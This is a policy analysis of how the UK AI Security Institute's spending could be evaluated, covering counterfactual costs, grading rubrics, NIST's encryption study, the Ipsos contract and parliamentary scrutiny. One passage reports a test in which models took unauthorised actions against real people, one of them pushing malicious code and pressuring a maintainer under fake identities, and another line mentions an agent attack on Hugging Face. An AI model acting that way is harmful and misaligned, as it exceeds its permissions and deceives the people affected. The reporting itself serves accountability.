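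The figure for talent is based on 50 specialists who each cost AISI £160,000, when companies would have paid £400,000 for each of them. HM Treasury tells officials to assume that anyone a programme hires leaves a job elsewhere, so the country loses what they would have done there. Their salary is usually a fair guide to that loss, but the salary AISI pays would be too low. What companies would have paid is an imperfect guide too. The public may lose more than £400,000 of benefit if a specialist would otherwise have worked on making models safer, but may lose less, or even gain, if she would have made them more capable without making them safer.

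Delays probably cost little at present, because AISI can't hold a model back and can often test while the developer is still doing its own checks. They would cost more if Parliament gave AISI the power to postpone a launch. Some of these costs fall on American companies and their users, and the Treasury's rules would normally leave those costs out. That is fair only if the analyst also leaves out the benefits to foreigners.

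Testing can also cause harm directly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July 2026 cyber test in which models acted against real people and organisations. AISI made 122 attempts with seven models to compare two simulated computer networks. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 attempts. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press one of its maintainers to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

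The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff did not notice it until 28 July. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable, and that nobody was monitoring the models as they worked. In some attempts, an error in the instructions had made the task appear to have no legitimate solution.

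HM Treasury divides the cost of a risk into the damage, the cost of putting things right, and the cost of prevention. As far as AISI knows, there was no damage. Putting things right took an investigation, a clean-up with the software platform GitHub, and a review of past tests. Prevention now includes tighter network controls and live monitoring. But an analyst should count the risk AISI took as well as the outcome. If the malicious code had a 2% chance of getting through and would then have done £200m of damage, the expected cost was £4m, the amount in the table.

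AISI argues that uncovering this kind of behaviour is its purpose, and the warning was valuable to other testers. However, it wasn't looking for this behaviour, and it already used tighter network controls in all its other tests. A fair comparison weighs the extra risk from open internet access against whatever a more tightly controlled test would have missed. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and a private testing company have reported similar incidents, so closing AISI would remove only its share of the risk.

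### Grading value instead of pricing it

DSIT already has a way to judge research spending without putting a monetary value on the results. Since 2019, it has assessed the value for money of its large international research funds with a rubric, a table that describes what poor, adequate, good and excellent performance looks like on each of several measures. For the International Science Partnerships Fund, DSIT groups the measures under four headings: economy (buying the right quality at the right price), efficiency (turning activities into outputs), effectiveness (whether the outputs have the intended effect) and equity (how fairly the benefits are shared).

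The evaluators write the descriptions to match the programme's theory of change and decide in advance what evidence to collect. They then grade a sample of projects or programmes from 1 to 4 on each measure, explain each grade and say how strong the evidence for it is. They average the grades across the sample to judge the fund as a whole.

*Value for Money* (Hepwoth, Sutherland and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of the Newton Fund, which spent about £652m on research with middle-income countries. Evaluators graded 50 of the fund's awards on 11 measures. The average grades were 2.6 for economy, 2.5 for efficiency, 2.8 for effectiveness and 2.6 for cost-effectiveness. The evaluators concluded that the fund was good value, although every average was between "adequate" and "good" and they had too little financial data to analyse costs in detail.

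The £1.5bn Global Challenges Research Fund (GCRF) had a similar assessment. DSIT's *GCRF value for money assessment* (2025) reports that 89% of the 81 awards in its sample performed adequately or better. "Adequate" meant that an award had generated value matching the resources invested. These ratings are expert opinions and don't show a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1, because the evaluators never measured the value and the resources in the same unit. The one ratio they attempted compared other funders' investment in the projects with the fund's own. It averaged 4, but ranged from 1.0 to 5.1 depending on which awards were in the sample.

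A rubric's greatest weakness is that it has no counterfactual. A project that would have gone ahead without the funding can still get top marks for excellent research. DSIT knows this, and examines causes separately through contribution analysis and by comparing which conditions tend to accompany success. It plans to use a comparison group only for a separate study of business performance. AISI could include additionality in the rubric itself, as in this illustration.

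| Measure | Poor (1) | Adequate (2) | Good (3) | Excellent (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: speed of reports | Most arrive after launch | Most arrive before launch | Most arrive a week before launch | Nearly all arrive two weeks before launch |
| Effectiveness: serious findings acted on within 90 days | Under 25% | 25–50% | 51–80% | Over 80%, with dated records |
| Additionality: findings new to the developer | Under 10% | 10–25% | 26–50% | Over 50% |

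AISI should report the three grades separately. An institute that scored 4 for speed, 4 for action and 1 for additionality would average 3, or "good", even though developers already knew nearly everything it told them.

For a body as young as AISI, a rubric is more useful than a benefit-cost ratio because it can use evidence from the first year and help managers see what to improve. But the Treasury can't use it to judge whether £66m is the right amount, because an institute that cost twice as much could get the same grades.

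### What NIST learned by looking back

NIST, the American standards agency, has estimated the monetary value of its work after companies had used it for years. Its studies are a useful precedent because much of what both NIST and AISI produce is measurement methods and standards that other people use.

The best known of these studies covers the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method of scrambling data that now protects bank transactions and online shopping. In 1996 NIST began planning a replacement for an older standard that faster computers were making vulnerable. It ran an open competition in which cryptographers from around the world tried to break one another's designs, and the US government adopted the winner in 2001.

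Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) estimated the programme's worth in *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996‐2017* by surveying organisations that use encryption and companies that build it into products. The central question, as quoted in CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard*, was what it would have cost industry to develop and adopt a strong successor without NIST's help. Counting the benefit as the expense industry was spared avoids having to guess how many thefts AES prevented.

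Seventy-four organisations gave answers that the researchers could convert into monetary values. The researchers divided the benefits to those organisations alone by all of NIST's costs and got a benefit-cost ratio of 29. The ratio rose to 70 when they extended the estimate to all 169 organisations that answered the survey, and to 1,976 when they extended it to large parts of the American economy. NIST announced the last result as a $250bn economic impact.

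The ratio of 29 is by far the most credible of the three because it includes no benefits to anyone outside the 74 organisations. The jump from 70 to 1,976 is justified only if the organisations that didn't respond benefited in much the same way as those that did. But people who rely heavily on encryption were probably more willing to complete the survey, which Leech and colleagues called relatively difficult. NIST also paid for the study, and its staff reviewed drafts.

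All three ratios rely on people's accounts of what they would have done without AES, up to two decades earlier. In *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Schneier (2019), a cryptographer, objected that industry would have accepted and used other available algorithms, but he agreed that the benefits of a trusted common standard exceed its cost by orders of magnitude. If 90% of the reported benefits would have happened anyway, the ratio of 29 would fall to 2.9. It would fall to 1 only if that share were about 97%, which is the switching value.

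A more general objection is that agencies choose successes for such studies. NIST chose a standard that much of the world uses, and an agency is unlikely to commission a survey about one that everybody ignored. NIST's earlier studies give this objection some support. According to Leech and colleagues, the benefit-cost ratios in those studies ranged from 3 to 113, so none of the projects studied lost money. This could mean that NIST's projects nearly always succeed, or that it seldom studies its failures.

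Research funding can be worthwhile even if most projects fail. The published figures imply that AES cost NIST about $30m in 1996 values and saved the 74 organisations about $875m. Another 28 projects of the same size could have achieved nothing, and the savings would still have covered the cost of all 29. This is a good defence of NIST's spending as a whole, provided that the analyst includes the cost of the failures, but it doesn't justify expecting the next project to return 29 times its cost.

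AISI could apply the same method to Inspect, its free testing software, by asking users what they would have spent on an alternative. If 50 organisations had each saved £300,000, the total would be £15m. That would probably be high relative to the cost of building Inspect, but the savings would cover less than a quarter of one year's £66m budget. To avoid studying only its successes, AISI could list all its projects now, while nobody knows which will succeed, and choose several at random for a full study in 2030.

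## The in-house analysis team and the outside evaluation

Somebody has to keep such a list of projects, choose the sample and carry out the studies. AISI began hiring people for this kind of work within months of opening, and its department later paid an outside company to evaluate the institute.

### The Analysis Team

In spring 2024 AISI advertised for a statistician to join its Analysis Team, which consisted of two economic advisers, a social researcher and a more junior economist. According to DSIT's *Statistical and Evaluation Analyst (AI Safety Institute)*, the team aimed to build a "credible evidence base" for the institute's investments, evaluate the impact of its work, and keep up with developments in frontier AI. The job required no background in AI and paid £38,860 to £42,765 a year, less than a third of AISI's top technical salary.

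The new analyst would help AISI's researchers with randomised trials, from choosing the participants to analysing the results. The analyst would also advise researchers on recording test results so that statisticians could use them later, help manage an outside evaluation of AISI, and run research into social harms such as bias and manipulation. Ministers removed bias from the institute's remit the following February.

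Advice on recording data may be the most useful of these tasks for a later evaluator, who can't recreate records that were never made. But much of the job had little to do with whether AISI's spending works. The trials measure what AI models do to people, so they are part of AISI's output. An analyst who helped design a trial shouldn't judge whether it was worth the money, and a team of five will struggle to keep the two roles separate. The trials are also likely to take priority when time is short, because they have participants scheduled and a study of AISI's own impact can be postponed.

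### What the department commissioned

DSIT awarded the outside evaluation to Ipsos on 17 September 2024 for £374,531.79 (DSIT, 2024). The contract, which BidStats lists as a monitoring and evaluation study of AISI, ran until 31 March 2026. Ipsos first had to propose several designs with a price for each and then carry out one of them.

DSIT said this "initial" evaluation would cover AISI's first two years, which ended in November 2025. It would include a process evaluation of how well the organisation had matured and an impact evaluation of its early effect on global AI safety, for instance through its research, its support for a new scientific field, and its efforts to get governments to agree on a response. DSIT wanted findings by early 2026, while AISI was still young enough to change easily.

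DSIT's examples of impact did not include developers fixing their models, which is now among the results AISI's supporters cite most often. The list was illustrative, so Ipsos may have studied fixes anyway. The contract notice asked for process and impact evaluations but did not mention an economic one. DSIT did include a light economic evaluation in its first study of the Open Networks Programme, which supports new mobile network technology. Unless Ipsos added something similar, its report can't show whether AISI was worth what it cost.

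Web and news searches up to the end of November 2026, eight months after the contract was due to end, found no published report. The searches did not cover the government's Evaluation Registry or the department's 2025/26 annual report, so either may contain an entry or a summary.

Officials may well have read the findings and acted on them. If so, the study has served one of its purposes, helping AISI improve. It has done much less for public accountability, because taxpayers can't see whether Ipsos was critical or how AISI responded.

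Outsiders who want to assess AISI have to rely mainly on what the government publishes about itself. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective" and gives four reasons. It cites the department's annual report for the dozens of vulnerabilities AISI has found, AISI itself for the spread of its testing tools, and a government press release for the similar institutes abroad. For the claim that AISI recruits well, it cites the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring and is the only one of the four sources outside AISI and its department. All four claims may be true, but none comes with an estimate of what would have happened without AISI.

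The findings were also due too late to inform the biggest decision about AISI's funding. In June 2025, the government announced £240m for the institute for 2026 to 2030, at least six months before Ipsos was supposed to report. The findings could have informed the further £120m announced in October 2026, if the Treasury saw them.

### The department's rules, and the end of the department

DSIT's guideline is to spend 1 to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluation. The £374,532 Ipsos contract would reach the 1% minimum only for a programme costing £37.5m or less. AISI's budget was £66m in 2025/26 alone, and Ipsos had to cover two years, so the contract was well below 1% of the spending it was meant to assess. This comparison leaves out the Analysis Team's salaries, however, and DSIT expected expensive programmes to spend a smaller share.

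The AISI evaluation contract was not unusually small by the department's standards. According to Contracts Finder (2025), DSIT paid £265,224 to evaluate its £250m programme to build supercomputers for AI research, or about 0.1% of the programme's cost. But most of that cost was for machines, and checking who uses a supercomputer is easier than finding out whether a secret test report changed a company's mind. At an assumed £900 a day, the AISI contract would buy about 416 days of consultants' time, or slightly more than one person working full-time for the length of the contract. That is enough for interviews, a survey and a few detailed case studies, but probably not for tracing hundreds of findings through developers' records.

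DSIT's evaluation strategy also required a steering group to challenge the evaluators of any programme that had a total budget over £40m and went to the department's Investment Committee for approval. The department promised to register all its evaluations and publish the reports promptly. For important evaluations by outside companies, it required a review of the lessons learned within three months of publication. The weakness of that deadline is that the department never has to hold the review if it doesn't publish the report.

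In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that AISI was to join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI went to a new business and science department. UKRI helps pay for the Alignment Project, so an evaluation of that fund must now gather records from two departments. By September a Cabinet Office spokesperson was answering journalists' questions about AISI, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* shows.

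It is unclear whether DSIT's evaluation rules still apply now that the department no longer exists. The Magenta Book and the Green Book apply across government, so AISI should still follow them. The 1 to 10% guideline probably still applies too, because DSIT took it from the Evaluation Task Force, which advises all departments. The £40m rule seems less likely to apply, because it depended on a committee that DSIT's permanent secretary chaired.

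The Ipsos report may have the same problem, because the department that commissioned it no longer exists and the officials who managed the contract may now work elsewhere. The Cabinet Office could settle both matters by adopting the old rules for AISI in writing and naming an official responsible for publishing the report.

### A yearly cycle

AI changes every few months, so an evaluation every few years is too infrequent for AISI. A yearly cycle that starts before the financial year begins in April would suit it better.

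Between January and March, AISI, the Treasury and the evaluators would agree on what they want to find out and which answers would change the funding. For the new £120m, they might ask how many important models AISI will test that it would otherwise have missed. The Treasury could decide in advance to move the money elsewhere if the answer is fewer than three.

Agreeing the questions early matters most when people disagree about what AISI is for. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British companies that test AI systems, advise the government on buying such testing, and study how to identify and trace AI agents. They also warn it against becoming a research funder, although it already gives out grants. Each of these aims needs a different measure. If nobody chooses among them until the money is spent, AISI can judge itself by whichever aim it came closest to achieving.

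From April, staff would log each finding on the day they report it, with its severity, who received it and what the recipient did in response. They would also log their access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and that AISI got its access back after 17 days. A log from those weeks would show which tests AISI postponed and whether any model went on sale before the testers saw it.

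Every three months, the Analysis Team would spend two weeks reviewing the log. It might pick 10 findings at random, check what had happened to each, and recommend one or two changes. AISI's director would reply in writing. The review would be quarterly because an annual one would usually come too late to improve the testing of the current generation of models.

The slower study needs an outside evaluator. Bidding for the Ipsos contract closed in June 2024, work began in September, and the contract lasted 18 months, making 21 months in all. AISI's department could instead commission one narrow study each autumn, perhaps on developers' fixes one year, grants the next, and advice to ministers the year after. Each could still take 18 months, but after the first, another would finish every year. Choosing a group of approved evaluators in advance would save most of the three months spent on hiring.

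The evaluators should set their deadline by the Treasury's timetable. The 2026 Budget was in late October, so a report at the end of August would have given officials about two months to use it. If the full study isn't ready by then, they should give officials a rough estimate in time for the decision. Suppose AISI is worth its cost as long as at least 10% of the fixes it prompts would not have happened otherwise. An interim estimate of 20 to 60% would then be enough to decide, because the whole range is above 10%.

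The cycle would be affordable under DSIT's old guideline. Even the minimum, £600,000 a year for AISI, would pay for a contract as large as Ipsos's every year and leave about £225,000 for reviews and expert advice.

### Dividing the work

| | In-house team | Outside evaluator | Sensible division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Works beside the testers and knows which records exist | Needs security clearance and developers' consent, and may see only what AISI chooses to show | Insiders keep the log; outsiders choose their own sample from it |
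| Speed | Can answer a question within days | Took three months to hire in Ipsos's case, with 18 more to do the work | Insiders do the quarterly reviews; outsiders do the yearly study |
| Independence | Depends on AISI for pay and promotion | Depends on AISI's department for payment and perhaps for the next contract | Outsiders judge impact and value for money |
| Skill | Economists and social researchers with AI experts down the corridor | Good at surveys and interviews, but may be unable to judge a technical finding | Outsiders bring in technical experts who have no ties to AISI or the developers |

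Neither group can do the whole job well alone. Outsiders would spend much of their budget finding out what happened if they didn't have the insiders' log, and few people would believe a favourable result that came only from insiders, even if it were correct.

AISI also uses outside companies as a middle option between its in-house team and an outside evaluator. DSIT's *AISI Analysis Call-off Contract (Full Service)* is a standing arrangement with a supplier that already knows AISI's work and takes on research projects as the institute needs them. The supplier offers much of the speed of an in-house team and provides extra staff, so it could be a good choice for the quarterly reviews. But it would be a poor judge of whether AISI deserves its budget, because it relies on AISI for its next project.

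Finding independent technical experts will be harder than finding consultants. British companies that test AI models, such as Apollo Research, could tell whether a finding was new or trivial. But if AISI accepts the proposal to help set the standards such companies must meet for government work, the companies would be evaluating a body that influences their sales. Academics in computer security, or testers from another country's institute, might be better choices.

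### A team that judges its employer

Rishi Sunak defended the institute he founded by saying, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). The same objection applies to AISI's Analysis Team when it evaluates AISI. In 2024 the team's most senior member was a Grade 6, the rank just below the senior civil service, so a critical report would have had to pass through the people it criticised.

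Hiring Ipsos only partly solved this problem, because the Analysis Team's duties included helping to manage the outside evaluation. That probably helped Ipsos find the right people and documents, but it also gave AISI a chance to influence whom Ipsos interviewed and what the drafts said. The arrangement makes a favourable report less convincing, even though nobody has shown that AISI misused it.

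It would help to give the head of analysis a separate reporting line, with each report going to a senior analyst outside AISI at the same time as to AISI's director. The director could correct errors and publish a reply but not edit the conclusions. DSIT had a Director of Analysis who could have received such reports. AISI's new department would need to give somebody the same role.

The evaluators should also publish their plan before they collect any results, listing the questions, the measures and what would count as failure. If they planned to report how many findings were new to developers and the final report leaves the number out, readers will notice. A published plan doesn't help if the department never releases the report, so the contract should also allow the evaluator to publish a version without secrets if the department hasn't done so within, say, three months of receiving it.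 Departments may resist such a clause, though it makes no difference to those that intend to publish anyway.

### Secrets

AISI has good reasons to keep some findings from the public, but secrecy can also hide poor performance.

In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each given AISI access to their latest models before release. The AI minister, Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament. In September, after a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, the Cabinet Office told LBC that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. The government may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but if officials disclose only the tests that took place, the public will think AISI's access is better than it is.

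Publishing the same figures every year would prevent this. AISI could give the number of frontier models released, the number it tested before release, and the typical length of access, without naming the models. Its trends report already does something similar by combining results from two years of model tests, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains. Combining figures offers less protection when there are few developers. If a total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's, so AISI should combine figures from at least three.

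For everything else, the government could appoint two or three outside reviewers with security clearance. They would read a random sample of the secret findings, check what happened after each, and publish a short statement on whether AISI's public account was fair. The reviewers should be a standing panel because vetting takes time.

The panel's members must have no financial ties to the companies, which rules out many of the obvious candidates in such a small field. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) describes how Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government whether some conflicts are too serious to manage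 by having the person step out of particular decisions. ARIA and Anthropic are both partners in the Alignment Project, so Clifford would be a poor choice to review that fund, even if he knows it well.

### Pressure for success stories

Almost everyone who talks about the AI Security Institute (AISI) in public has a reason to praise it. When the Cabinet Office responded to the report about Anthropic's missing model, it called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", which describes what the government spends rather than what that spending achieves. In December 2025, a few months before the outside findings were due, AISI published its director's list of ten achievements, which he introduced by saying how proud he was of the organisation. Directors normally write this way at the end of a year, and it is harmless unless people treat the list as an evaluation.

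The pressure has grown as AISI has moved closer to the prime minister. At the end of November 2026, Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human control, and he asked AISI to publish a letter it had sent to brief him on the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) appeared on the government's website the same day. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A study that found AISI's warnings unreliable would now embarrass the prime minister, whose office oversees the institute. But he also has more reason than most ministers to want to know how reliable those warnings are.

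Choosing cases at random is the best protection against a report full of successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AISI logs 100 serious findings in a year and 30 of them lead to a change. If AISI suggests 10 case studies, all 10 may be successes. A random 10 would include three successes on average, and the chance that all 10 would be successes is less than 1 in 500,000. AISI can present its strongest cases in a separate chapter.

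Random selection works only if the log is complete and accurate. Once a year, an auditor could ask the developers to confirm the dates and fixes in 20 entries, and search emails and test reports for serious findings that were never logged. The search matters more, because staff are more likely to leave out an embarrassing case than to invent a good one.

### Parliament and the auditors

Committees of MPs can question ministers in public and publish the answers. In her letter of 4 September 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan what the government had learned from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, whether developers have to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. She did not ask what AISI's money had achieved or where its evaluation was. Both would be useful questions, since a request for the Ipsos report would force the government to produce it or explain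 in public why it won't.

Committees often hear about decisions only after ministers have made them, as happened when AISI changed its name. The move to the prime minister's office also lets MPs ask about AISI at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November Burnham told the committee that AISI believes, though it is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. At the next session, the chairs could ask how many of AISI's earlier forecasts came true.

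The National Audit Office (NAO) is better equipped for a detailed investigation. It examines public spending for Parliament, is independent of the government, and has a legal right to see the documents that departments hold. That right doesn't extend to the developers' own files. The law also bars the NAO from questioning the aims of a policy, so it could investigate whether AISI spends its money well but not whether Britain should have such an institute.

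In late November 2026, the latest work on the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page included no study of AISI. The NAO did audit DSIT's accounts for 2025/26, but a financial audit checks whether the figures are right and doesn't assess what the money achieved. The NAO may reasonably think larger programmes should come first, since UKRI spends about £1.2bn a year on research facilities and equipment alone, about 20 times AISI's budget.

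The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) examined that spending, and several of its criticisms could apply to AISI. The auditors found that some early proposals contained serious underestimates of the projects' difficulty. UKRI spent £46m of a £49m budget on upgrading a research aircraft and then decided to retire it. UKRI had not done enough to challenge optimism from the research councils, which wanted money for their own priorities. It had also issued no specific guidance on monitoring its facilities' performance, and DSIT told the auditors that the resulting inconsistency made it harder to report on the facilities' impact. AISI could avoid this inconsistency by keeping one log in one format from the start.

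The same report includes a success story about the NAO, which says its work in 2024 brought benefits of £5.3bn, or about £53 for every £1 it cost. That may be accurate, but it is the NAO's own figure for its own work, and it raises the same question as AISI's figures about how much of the benefit would have happened anyway.

In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which became law in January 2019, requires each large federal agency to appoint an evaluation officer for their expertise and without regard to their politics. Every four years, the agency must also publish a learning agenda, which lists the questions it needs to answer and how it plans to answer them. Each year, it must publish a plan for its main evaluations.

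The law applies to the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST and therefore CAISI (WSOC-TV gives the centre's latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). But it doesn't require Commerce to evaluate every small programme, and a centre with about $10m a year could easily be left out. An agency can also publish an excellent evaluation agenda and then carry out few of the studies.

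Even so, the American rules have the clear advantage that reorganising a department doesn't put them in doubt. If Parliament gives AISI a legal footing, as ministers planned in 2024, it could use the same law to require an independent evaluation every three years and set a deadline for publishing it.
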